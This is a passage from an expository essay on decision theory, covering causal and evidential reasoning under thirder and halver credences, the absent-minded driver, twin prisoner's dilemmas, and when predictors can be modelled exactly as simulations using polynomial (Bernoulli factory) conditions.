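Thirding agrees with the ex ante view beyond Newcomb's problem too. Suppose that everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, and that each copy draws its action independently from that policy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. They call thirding "consistency" and halving "Z-consistency", and their paper is about forgetful agents rather than predictors, but the mathematics is the same. Cooper and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer with the exact result that a policy is ratifiable in this sense if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise the ex ante payoff at a positive initial rate.

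The proof is short when there are two actions, A and B, and the agent takes A with probability p. For each decision point s, let n(s) be the expected number of times it occurs. Let d(s) be the causal effect of A there, meaning the expected payoff of taking A rather than B at that point while following the policy everywhere else. Now raise p by a tiny amount ε. At each decision point, the agent switches from B to A with probability ε. The chance that it switches at two points in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The change in ex ante payoff is therefore ε multiplied by the sum of n(s)d(s) over all decision points, and the slope of the payoff is

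slope = sum of n(s)d(s).

The thirder's credence in being at s is n(s)/N, where N is the expected total number of decision points. A causal reasoner therefore calculates that A is better than B by the sum of n(s)d(s)/N, which is the slope divided by N. Since N is positive, this difference has the same sign as the slope, so the agent never gains by deviating from the best policy. If the best policy has p strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero and the agent is indifferent between A and B. If the best policy is p = 1, the slope there cannot be negative, so A is at least as good as B. Similarly, if the best policy is p = 0, the slope there cannot be positive, so B is at least as good as A.

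In the coin model, the real choice occurs once and has effect −K, while the simulated choice occurs m times on average and has effect M each time. Multiplying each effect by its expected number of occurrences and adding the results gives mM − K, as before. A simulation that affects nothing contributes zero. Halving fails because its credences are not proportional to n(s), so it weights the causal effects wrongly.

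*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that problems of this kind always have an ex ante optimal policy, and therefore at least one ratifiable policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the guarantee to games with several players. A ratifiable policy need not be optimal, because the slope can be zero at a policy that is not the best. In the coin model, the slope is the same at every p, so unless it is exactly zero, the only ratifiable policy is the best one. This is not guaranteed when the predictor's response to the policy is curved.

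### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example tests the theorem in a case where the slope varies. A driver in a bar is planning his route home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look alike, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

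If he cannot randomise, his best plan is to continue at every intersection, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an intersection with that plan in mind, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon the plan, even though his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

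Suppose he can randomise, and continues with probability p at each intersection. His ex ante payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. On this policy, he reaches the first intersection with certainty and the second with probability 2/3. Thirding therefore gives credence 3/5 to the first and 2/5 to the second. If he continues at the first, he reaches the second, where he exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, so his expected payoff is 2.

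| | At the first intersection (3/5) | At the second intersection (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| **Continue** | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The driver is indifferent, so the optimal policy is ratifiable. The formula for the slope gives the same answer. Continuing rather than exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection, which the driver reaches once, and loses 3 at the second, which the driver reaches p times on average. The expected net gain is 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p.

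Halving gives credence 2/3 to the first intersection. Continuing then seems to be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver wants to continue more often than the best policy allows. The only ratifiable policy under halving is to continue with probability about 0.74. It yields 1.316 instead of 1.333, a small loss that shows the theorem does not hold for halving.

Thirding is a less reliable guide to what the situation is worth. The optimal policy is worth 4/3 from the bar, but 8/5 to a thirder at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), reports an observation by Grove and Halpern that the driver, once at an intersection, would refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit, although he would have considered it fair in the bar. The thirder's figure is higher because it gives double weight to journeys that pass through two intersections. The theorem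 guarantees agreement about which acts to take at the optimal policy, but not about how much the agent should pay to enter or leave a problem.

The calculation also assumes that the driver controls only what he does now. If he thinks he can choose a new exit probability for the rest of the journey, while keeping his beliefs about where he is, the only plan he will not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan has an ex ante payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry insist a driver at one intersection can determine the action only there. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it is just as mysterious for someone to believe that changing his mind now is a one-off, when he will reason in identical circumstances later. They think both assumptions have some appeal and neither is valid in every case.

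This seems a fair response for one person at two intersections, because a person can sometimes make a resolution and keep it. It is weaker, at least on a causal view, when the two decision points belong to a simulation and a real person. The simulation cannot make a resolution for the real person, and any correlation between their choices is the kind of dependence that CDT excludes.

### Agents that make different observations

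In the driver's problem, every decision point looks the same. Taylor's 2016 result also covers agents that may observe different things at different points. At each step in her problems, the agent receives an observation and acts on it without remembering earlier steps. Taylor proves that if a policy is the best overall, every action it recommends after a given observation is also best by causal reasoning. This holds when the agent uses thirder credences about which of the points with that observation it is at, and expects to follow the policy elsewhere. The proof makes the same kind of small change to the policy, one observation at a time.

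Taylor lists the absent-minded driver, Newcomb's problem with opaque or transparent boxes, and counterfactual mugging among the problems her framework covers. The Newcomb cases and counterfactual mugging fit only if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent, and the modeller has to separate that copy from the rest of the predictor. In updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that was best before it made any observations. Her result offers a new way to see such an agent, as a causal reasoner with thirder credences that also has some way to ensure its policy is the best overall, not just one that no local change improves.

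This is hard to ensure. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when all decision points look alike, so no efficient method for solving every such problem is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also show that the policies CDT endorses with thirding are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. A program can therefore search for them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) focuses on these policies because they suit such algorithms. An agent with limited computing power can use causal reasoning with thirding to look for a good policy as well as to justify one.

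### Why evidential reasoners use halving

An evidential reasoner needs different credences, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what every copy does. In the coin model, let w be its credence that the predictor simulated. If the predictor simulated, one-boxing indicates that both copies one-box, which yields M, and two-boxing indicates that both two-box, which yields K. If the predictor guessed, one-boxing loses K. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore w(M − K) − (1 − w)K = wM − K. Under halving, w equals m, so the advantage is mM − K, the same as it is ex ante. Under thirding, w is 2m/(1 + m), which is higher than m, and so too high, whenever 0 < m < 1.

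With K at $1,000 and 75% accuracy, one-boxing is the better choice when M exceeds the following amounts:

| Standpoint | M must exceed |
|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | $2,000 |
| **CDT with thirding** | $2,000 |
| **CDT with halving** | $3,000 |
| **EDT with halving** | $2,000 |
| **EDT with thirding** | $1,500 |

If M is $1,800, an evidential reasoner who uses thirding takes one box, even though one-boxing is worth $1,350 ex ante and two-boxing is worth $1,450. Critics call this double counting. Thirding gives extra weight to the world with the simulation because that world has two copies of the agent in it, and an evidential reasoner then also credits itself with both copies' choices. A causal reasoner credits itself with only one copy's choice, so it needs the extra weight to account for the other copy.

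The same explanation applies to exact copies in general. Halving keeps the prior odds between the courses of events in which the decision arises, and an evidential reasoner imagines changing its policy at every point that looks like the present one. It therefore values each policy at its ex ante payoff, apart from constants its choice cannot affect. If all decision points look alike, EDT with halving endorses exactly the ex ante optimal policies. Tewolde and colleagues show that if they do not, every ex ante optimal policy still passes the test of EDT with halving, and every policy that passes this test also passes the test of CDT with thirding. Neither converse holds. In the earlier example of the button that pays $10 only if the agent presses it at both wakings, never pressing is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding, but an evidential reasoner who uses halving rejects it.

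Double counting can lead to a guaranteed loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. For example, suppose Beauty can accept a bet on Sunday that pays $17 on heads and costs $14 on tails, for an expected value of $1.50. At each waking, she can accept another that costs $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. If she uses thirding and EDT, she expects to win the waking bet twice on tails, so she values accepting it at (1/3)(−$19) + (2/3)($12), or about $1.67. She takes every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands. A causal thirder counts only one $6 win and declines the waking bet. An evidential halver also declines it, because 0.5 × (−$19) + 0.5 × $12 is negative.

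The post also quotes an example from the researcher Paul Christiano. An agent who thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator outputs "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet at 99%, but updating and then applying EDT can lead it to accept much worse odds. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent have calculators, and one of the calculators is wrong. If the statement is true, 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, only one does. A copy that sees "true" therefore has odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true. If it also cares about the copies' total winnings and expects the others who see "true" to bet as it does, it multiplies the odds by 99 again and will bet at almost 9,801 to 1.

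The post nevertheless defends combining EDT with thirding. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, because taking all of them guarantees a loss. If she cannot, then when she wakes she thinks that tails is twice as likely as heads, and that her choice is evidence of what she does at any other waking. According to the post, she has no reason to ignore either fact. On this view, the certain loss shows only that Beauty would have liked to bind herself in advance, not that she chose wrongly when she woke. This position is coherent, but it gives up on matching the ex ante optimal policy when commitment is impossible, the aim that led causal theorists to thirding.

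The author also argues that halving does not always protect an evidential reasoner. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs bets that guarantee a loss for evidential reasoners, whether they are halvers or thirders. The bets work when an agent's choice is evidence about what it does at points where its information is different but symmetric. In another case, one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket if a fair coin lands heads, and all ten get one if it lands tails. Anyone in a red jacket can accept a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A halver in a red jacket keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, so if she cares only about her own money, the bet seems to be worth $2. But before anyone gets a jacket, each person can expect to lose $0.25 on average from a policy of accepting, because the chance of winning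 $5 is only 1/20 and the chance of losing $1 is 1/2. Halving works for EDT when the agents in the same situation make the same choice and care equally about one another's payoffs.

The defenders' most general objection is that what an agent believes about its location should not depend on which decision theory it accepts or whether it is selfish. Someone who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct cannot adopt both halving and thirding. This is also a problem for causal theorists, because if halving is the correct response to Sleeping Beauty, a causal reasoner with correct beliefs takes both boxes in the $2,500 example and earns $250 less on average than it could have. Conitzer warns in his paper on rational choice that bad results in such games may have causes unrelated to the agent's beliefs, and he does not think thirding's success in additive games settles which beliefs are correct. A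 causal theorist who wants to use the theorem therefore has to defend thirding on independent grounds or treat it only as a device for reaching good policies.

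## Which predictors can be represented exactly by simulations

When everything that depends on an agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. But few predictors are exact copies. A predictor may run a copy several times and combine the results, make errors in some pattern, or track the agent without copying it. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask when a predictor behaves as if it consulted only copies, so that the result for copies still applies.

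### Dependants and dependence functions

A dependant is any part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. A dependence function F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. If there are two actions and the agent takes the first with probability p, the dependant takes it with probability F(p).

The predictor and the agent need not have the same actions. In Newcomb's problem, filling the opaque box can count as the predictor's version of one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2, which is 1/4 if the agent never one-boxes and 3/4 if it always does. F describes how the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's but not the mechanism behind it, so a simulation, a brain scan and a family resemblance could all have the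 same F.

In Cooper and colleagues' framework, each dependant has a dependence function that maps the agent's policy to the dependant's policy. Decision points occur one at a time, and at each one the dependant there draws an action from its policy, independently of all earlier draws. The agent's own choice is one of these points, and its dependence function is F(p) = p.

### Sampling the agent

An exact simulation model of a dependant consists of a number N and a rule g. The dependant draws N independent actions from the agent's policy, as if it ran N simulations and watched what each one did. The rule g turns the N results into probabilities for the dependant's own action. The model is exact if averaging over all possible results gives the right answer for every policy:

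F(p) = E[g(A₁, …, A_N)],

where A₁ to A_N are the sampled actions and E stands for the average. Some dependence functions have simple models:

| F(p) | Samples | Rule for taking the first action |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | Copy the sample |
| 1 − p | 1 | Do the opposite of the sample |
| 1/4 + p/2 | 1 | Copy the sample with probability 3/4, otherwise do the opposite |
| p² | 2 | Take it only if both samples did |
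| p² − p³ | 3 | Take it only if the first two samples did and the third did not |

*Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2022) uses the last example to introduce a problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1990s. The problem is to use flips of a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p to produce a new coin that lands heads with probability f(p). A predictor that can only watch simulations act faces the same task, because it sees actions but not the probability behind them. The one difference is that an exact simulation model fixes N in advance, while in the coin problem the number of flips may depend on how they land and has no upper limit.

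### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues' main example involves a dependant that does not obviously simulate anyone. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora will face the choice twice, because her captors will give her a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories and wake her on two occasions. If she defects on either occasion, her testimony incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her payoffs are:

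| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation on both occasions gains Dorothea 3 whatever Dorothea does. The twins reason very similarly, so Dorothea regards her own policy as evidence about her sister's. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

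F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This function rises from 1/6 at p = 0, through 1/2 at p = 1/2, to 5/6 at p = 1. Theodora is therefore like Dorothea but more indecisive, since she defects one time in six even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate.

Suppose that at each waking Theodora takes three independent samples of Dorothea's action. The chance that at least two of them are cooperative is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which equals 3p² − 2p³. If Theodora follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6, she cooperates with probability

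(5/6)(3p² − 2p³) + (1/6)(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is exactly F(p), so Dorothea can model her sister as running three simulations of her at each waking, six in all. The real choice brings the number of decision points to seven. Under thirding, Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is in a simulation and 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea. Halving gives the same credences because there are seven decision points however events turn out.

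Dorothea can now calculate the causal effect of cooperating. If she is herself, it costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her action matters only when the other two samples from the same waking disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. The expected gain in a simulation is

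2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 = 4p(1 − p)F(p).

The overall lead of cooperating over defecting is therefore

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2]/7.

The ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², because Dorothea gains 2 whenever she defects and 3 whenever Theodora cooperates twice. Its slope is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, exactly seven times the lead. The following table compares the two at several policies:

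| Probability of cooperating | Lead of cooperating | Ex ante payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −2/7 | 2.08 | Yes |
| **About 0.36** | 0 | 1.68 | Yes |
| **0.5** | 1/7 | 1.75 | No |
| **About 0.88** | 0 | 2.19 | Yes |
| **1** | −2/7 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and it is ratifiable. Two other policies are also ratifiable, including the worst one, at about 0.36.

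Cooperating with certainty is neither ratifiable nor optimal. It is not ratifiable because when p is 1, the other two samples always agree, so no single simulation can change a majority and cooperating gains nothing. It is not optimal ex ante because F is flat near p = 1, so Dorothea can defect occasionally with almost no effect on her sister, and she gains 2 each time she does. No single simulation can change a majority when p is 0 either, so a Dorothea who expects to defect has no causal reason to cooperate.

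Dorothea's credence of 6/7 is hard to accept as a literal belief, because nothing in the story suggests that Theodora runs three simulations of her sister. The credence makes more sense as a tool for finding good policies.

If assigning credence to being the dependant is a device, the agent has to do it even when it could tell that it is not the dependant. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which the twins wear shoes of different colours. An agent that rules out being its twin by looking at its shoes may be unable to reach the ex ante optimal policy by causal reasoning, even though the twin's policy still varies with its own. They therefore do not require an agent to restrict its credence to points where it would make the same observations.

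### The polynomial condition

Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function has an exact model with N samples if and only if the probability of every action the dependant might take can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with degree at most N and no negative coefficients. With two actions, let q = 1 − p. Both F and 1 − F must then be sums of terms such as p²q, with no negative coefficients.

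One direction of the proof follows from how sampling works. Any sequence of N results in which the first action occurs k times has probability p^k q^(N−k), as *A Practical Implementation of the Bernoulli Factory* (2011) notes for coins. The rule g multiplies this by a probability, which cannot be negative. Summing over all the sequences gives a polynomial of the required kind.

For the other direction, one has to recover the rule from the polynomial. Theodora's function appears to fail the condition, since it contains the term −(4/3)p³. But p + q equals 1, so multiplying a term by p + q changes how it looks without changing its value. Multiplying 1/6 by (p + q)³ and 2p² by (p + q) brings every term up to the third degree:

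F = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²q + (1/2)pq² + (1/6)q³.

No coefficient is negative now. One sequence has three cooperative samples, three sequences have two, three have one, and one has none. Dividing the coefficients by these counts gives a probability of 5/6 that Theodora cooperates after two or three cooperative samples and 1/6 after one or none, which is the majority rule again.

The division always produces a valid probability. The polynomials for the dependant's actions add up to 1, which equals (p + q)^N. When every term has degree N, their coefficients therefore add up to the coefficients of (p + q)^N, which are the numbers of sequences. No coefficient is negative, so each lies between 0 and the number of sequences it corresponds to.

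Searching for a form without negative coefficients could take a long time, but with two actions there is a simpler test. A polynomial F has an exact model if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

- F is constantly 0 or constantly 1;
- F is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

In the second case, F may still equal 0 or 1 when p itself is 0 or 1.

The test is necessary because every sequence of samples is possible when the agent randomises. If F is 0 at some p strictly between 0 and 1, the rule must give probability 0 after every sequence, so F is 0 everywhere. Likewise, if F is 1 at such a p, it is 1 everywhere. A result stated in *Fast simulation of new coins from old* can be used to show that the test is also sufficient. If all the terms of a polynomial in x and y have the same degree, and the polynomial is positive whenever x and y are both positive,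 then multiplying it by x + y enough times removes all the negative coefficients. If F passes the test, this can be done for both F and 1 − F.

*Uniform approximation and Bernstein polynomials with coefficients* reaches the same condition from research on digital circuits that compute with random bits. Such a circuit can compute a polynomial only if certain coefficients are valid probabilities, as they must be in the rule g.

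The test does not extend to three or more actions in the obvious way. Cooper and colleagues show that a polynomial dependence function has an exact model if each of the dependant's actions has positive probability at every policy, including policies that never use some of the agent's actions. But they also give an example that is positive whenever the agent uses all its actions and still has no exact model. Let the agent take three actions with probabilities a, b and c, and let the dependant take the first with probability

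c[(a − 1/2)² + c²/4].

Consider two policies that both have c = 0.01. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.49, the dependant takes the first action with probability 0.00000025. If a is 0 and b is 0.99, that probability is about 0.0025, roughly 10,000 times as high. Suppose the dependant's action depended only on N samples from the policy. Each action is at least a third as likely under the first policy as under the second, so each sequence of N samples is at least (1/3)^N times as likely. The dependant's chance of taking the first action could then be at most 3^N times as high under the second policy as under the first. The actual ratio grows without limit as c gets smaller, so no fixed number of samples is enough.

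Functions that are not polynomials have no exact model. Simulations therefore cannot exactly represent a second version of the twin problem, in which F contains a square root, or any predictor that fills a box if and only if p is above some threshold.

### A predictor that no number of samples can match

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the two-action test with a polynomial that fails it:

F(p) = 4p(1 − p).

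A dependant with this function never takes the first action if the agent's choice is certain either way, and always takes it if the agent randomises evenly.

Suppose the dependant worked by sampling the agent's action N times. If the agent never takes the first action, all N samples are of the second, and the dependant must then take the second as well. But an agent that randomises evenly (p = 1/2) also produces N samples of the second action with probability (1/2)^N. The dependant would then take the second action when it was supposed to be certain to take the first. Taking more samples makes this mistake rarer but cannot rule it out.

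The algebra fails in a less obvious place. F itself is 4pq, which has no negative coefficient. The trouble is the probability of the other action:

1 − 4pq = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

This is zero when p and q are both 1/2. A sum of terms with no negative coefficients could be zero there only if every coefficient were zero, and then it would be zero everywhere.

An exact model exists if the peak is slightly lower. Let F(p) = 4hp(1 − p), where h is the probability at p = 1/2. With h = 0.9, nine samples are just enough. The dependant takes the first action with the following probabilities:

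| Split among the nine samples | Probability of taking the first action |
|---|---|
| **5 to 4** | 1 |
| **6 to 3** | 0.9 |
| **7 to 2** | 0.7 |
| **8 to 1** | 0.4 |
| **9 to 0** | 0 |

With h = 0.99, the dependant needs 99 samples, and the number grows without limit as h approaches 1. This fits a general estimate by Powers and Reznick, discussed in *Degree bound of Pólya Positivstellensatz* (2018), of how many times one must multiply a positive polynomial by the sum of its variables to make all its coefficients positive. The estimate is larger when the polynomial's lowest value is small compared with its coefficients. Here the lowest value of 1 − F is 1 − h, so the estimate grows as the dependant gets closer to certainty.

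Letting the dependant decide when to stop sampling would not help with h = 1. To behave correctly at p = 0, it must sometimes stop after a run of the second action and take that action itself. An agent that randomises evenly could produce the same run, and the dependant would then wrongly take the second action. *Experimental Quantum Bernoulli Factories via Bell-Basis Measurements* (2026) accordingly classes 4p(1 − p) as impossible to construct from ordinary coins. It reports an experiment that produced the function by jointly measuring pairs of quantum coins, which are physical systems whose quantum state encodes p. The method used four quantum coins on average, whatever p was. A predictor could in principle do something similar with an agent's quantum randomising device, but it would not then be simulating the agent's choices.

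### Could the predictor read the policy instead?

A predictor that has an agent's source code could compute p directly and then toss a coin with bias 4p(1 − p). This is a natural way to predict a program, so requiring the predictor to use samples may seem arbitrary. Alternatively, the agent could believe that, if it is the simulation, its choice determines the whole policy that the predictor reads.

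Cooper and colleagues reject this alternative because it can exclude the ex ante optimal policy even when sampling would allow that policy. Their example is a variant of the offer in which an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. The predictor runs four simulations. If all four take the same box, it puts $3 in the other box. If all four take neither, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. If the simulations disagree, it leaves both boxes empty.

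The best policy is to take a box only about 4.6% of the time, for an average gain of about one cent. All four simulations then refuse about 83% of the time, in which case the predictor fills one of the boxes, and the agent occasionally benefits by taking a box. If the agent took boxes more often, the simulations' choices would differ more often and the predictor would leave more boxes empty.

An agent that may be one of the four simulations takes the cost of disagreement into account. The other three will probably refuse, so if it takes a box, it will probably cause the predictor to leave both boxes empty. An agent that thinks its choice determines the whole policy overlooks this cost, because it imagines all four simulations switching together, in which case the predictor still puts $3 in a box. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable for that agent. CDT with thirding depends on the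 effect of a small change in policy. Changing one sample while holding the others fixed measures that effect correctly, but replacing the whole policy does not.

### Every exact model gives the same advice

If every dependant in a problem has an exact model, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. Cooper and colleagues prove this by replacing each of a dependant's decision points with a chain of N simulations. The expanded problem records what each simulation did, applies the rule g after the last one, and then continues as the original problem would. Each of Theodora's wakings becomes a chain of three choices by copies of Dorothea.

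The expanded problem contains only exact copies of the agent, and each policy has the same ex ante payoff as in the original problem. The result for exact copies therefore applies, so the slope of the ex ante payoff determines which policies are ratifiable, and the best policy is always ratifiable.

The ex ante payoff in such a problem is usually a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as it is for the twins. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* shows that finding the best policy for an agent that forgets its earlier choices is in theory equivalent to maximising a polynomial over the set of possible policies.

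A dependence function that has one exact model has infinitely many, because the dependant can always run extra simulations and ignore them. Suppose Theodora runs four simulations at each waking and ignores the first. There are then nine decision points, and Dorothea's credence in being simulated rises from 6/7 to 8/9. But a quarter of the simulations now have no effect, so the average gain from cooperating in a simulation falls to three-quarters of what it was. The lead of cooperating becomes

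(8/9) × (3/4) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/9) × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2]/9.

The same policies are ratifiable, because only the denominator has changed. If Theodora ran 1,000 idle simulations at each waking in addition to the three that count, the denominator would be 2,007 and Dorothea's credence in being simulated would be 2,006/2,007.

The same holds for every problem with exact models. The slope of the ex ante payoff depends on the dependence functions and not on the choice of N or g, so an agent that knows how a predictor responds to its policy does not need to know how many simulations the predictor runs. This is useful in practice, but it makes the agent's credence that it is in a simulation harder to treat as a belief about the world. If Dorothea knows only F, she has no basis for choosing between a credence of 6/7 and one of 2,006/2,007. The size of cooperation's advantage is equally arbitrary,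 so she can use only its sign to decide.

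## Predictors that simulations can only approximate

An exact simulation model exists only when a dependant's behaviour is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and many smooth curves are not polynomials. Cooper and colleagues use a second version of the twin problem to ask what a causal reasoner can do without an exact model. They try larger and larger samples, then simulation models accurate only near the policy the agent expects to follow, and finally a way of dividing credence that does not involve simulations. These methods cover far more predictors than exact models do, but the resulting credences are harder to interpret as beliefs about where the agent is.

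### Dorothea's medication

Dorothea still gains 2 by defecting and 3 if Theodora cooperates at both of her wakings. This time Dorothea takes a drug while she is deciding. With probability 0.2 the drug confuses her and she chooses at random, and otherwise it has no effect. If she would cooperate with probability p when clear-headed, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 overall.

Dorothea thinks that Theodora is exactly as likely to cooperate at both wakings as she herself is to cooperate once. Theodora's two choices are independent, so the chance that she cooperates at any one waking must be the square root of that figure:

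F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

This rises from 0.316 at p = 0 to 0.949 at p = 1. The ex ante payoff is much simpler, because squaring F removes the root:

2[1 − (0.8p + 0.1)] + 3(0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p.

The best policy is therefore to cooperate for certain, for an expected payoff of 2.9.

The real Dorothea now counts as a dependant too, since the drug comes between her policy and what she does. She has an exact model with one sample, in which she copies the sample with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. Choosing to cooperate raises her chance of cooperating by only 0.8, so if she is the real Dorothea, it lowers her expected payoff by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Theodora has no exact model.

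### More and more samples

Suppose that at each waking Theodora draws N samples of Dorothea's action, calculates the share in which Dorothea cooperates, and applies F to that share instead of to p. If Dorothea cooperates in three of four samples, Theodora cooperates with probability √(0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1), or about 0.84. Her average probability of cooperating differs slightly from the correct value, F(p), because F is curved and the share varies between sets of samples. At p = 1/2 the correct probability is 0.7071, while the average is 0.6325 with one sample, 0.6903 with four and 0.7065 with a hundred.

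Cooper and colleagues prove that this approximation can be made arbitrarily accurate whenever F is continuous. With two actions, F is continuous between 0 and 1, so for any tolerance there is a distance δ, the same for every p, such that F changes by less than the tolerance whenever p moves by less than δ. The variance of the sampled share is at most 1/(4N), so the share differs from p by δ or more with probability at most 1/(4Nδ²). The error is therefore at most the tolerance plus 1/(4Nδ²), and the second term goes to zero as N grows. Continuity is also necessary, because sampling produces only polynomials, and polynomials cannot uniformly approximate a curve with a jump.

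The best policies of the approximate problems also approach the best policies of the real one. Policies at least a given distance from every ex ante optimal policy all fall short of the maximum payoff by at least some fixed amount. Once every approximate payoff is within less than half that amount of the true one, none of these policies can be the best in the approximate problem. Each approximate problem has an exact simulation model, so its best policies are ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. The agent can therefore approach the ex ante optimum through a series of ratifiable policies, although a contrived series of approximations can make almost any other policy a limit of ratifiable ones too.

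In the twins' case, suppose Dorothea is one of the N simulations at some waking. By cooperating instead of defecting, she raises the sampled share by 1/N. The slope of F is 0.4/F(p), so Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking rises by about 0.4/[N × F(p)]. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, and the probability of that is about F(p). The two factors of F(p) cancel, so the chance that Theodora cooperates twice rises by about 0.4/N, which is worth 1.2/N to Dorothea.

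There are 2N simulations and one real Dorothea. Under thirding, the lead of cooperating over defecting is therefore about

[2N/(2N + 1)] × 1.2/N − [1/(2N + 1)] × 1.6 = 0.8/(2N + 1).

This is positive, so cooperation wins when N is large. For small N the approximation is rougher, and the exact lead depends on what Dorothea expects to do:

| Samples at each waking | Credence in being a simulation | Lead if she expects to cooperate | Lead if she expects to defect |
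|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2/3 | 0.667 | −0.133 |
| **3** | 6/7 | 0.144 | 0.007 |
| **10** | 20/21 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| **100** | 200/201 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |

With one or two samples, a Dorothea who expects to defect has no causal reason to change her mind, so both defecting and cooperating are ratifiable. With three samples, cooperating for certain is the only ratifiable policy.

As N grows, the lead shrinks towards zero, and so does Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea rather than a simulation. The series has no final model for her to believe in. If Theodora ran infinitely many simulations, Dorothea would be certain that she was in one of them and that her own choice made no difference. The method gives her good beliefs only for a series of problems similar to the one she faces.

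### Models that are accurate nearby

Under thirding, whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on the slope of the ex ante payoff at that policy. A simulation model will therefore give a causal reasoner the right verdict if it matches Theodora's probability of cooperating at that policy and the rate at which this probability changes when the policy changes slightly. The model does not need to predict what she would do under very different policies.

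Cooper and colleagues therefore let the number of samples N and the rule g vary with the policy the agent expects to follow. For small changes to that policy, the model's error must shrink faster than the change itself, but the model may be badly wrong for all other policies.

To test cooperating for certain, one simulation at each waking is enough. Suppose Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. As p varies, this model traces the straight line that touches F at p = 1. There are three decision points, so Dorothea has credence 2/3 that she is a simulation and 1/3 that she is herself. In a simulation, cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 0.422. Theodora cooperates at the other waking with probability 0.949, so the gain is 3 × 0.422 × 0.949 = 1.2. The lead of cooperating is

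(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 = 4/15,

or about 0.27, and cooperating for certain is ratifiable. According to the same model, Theodora would cooperate with probability 0.527 if Dorothea were certain to defect, when the true figure is 0.316. This does not matter to a causal reasoner who expects to cooperate, because she never evaluates a wholesale change of policy.

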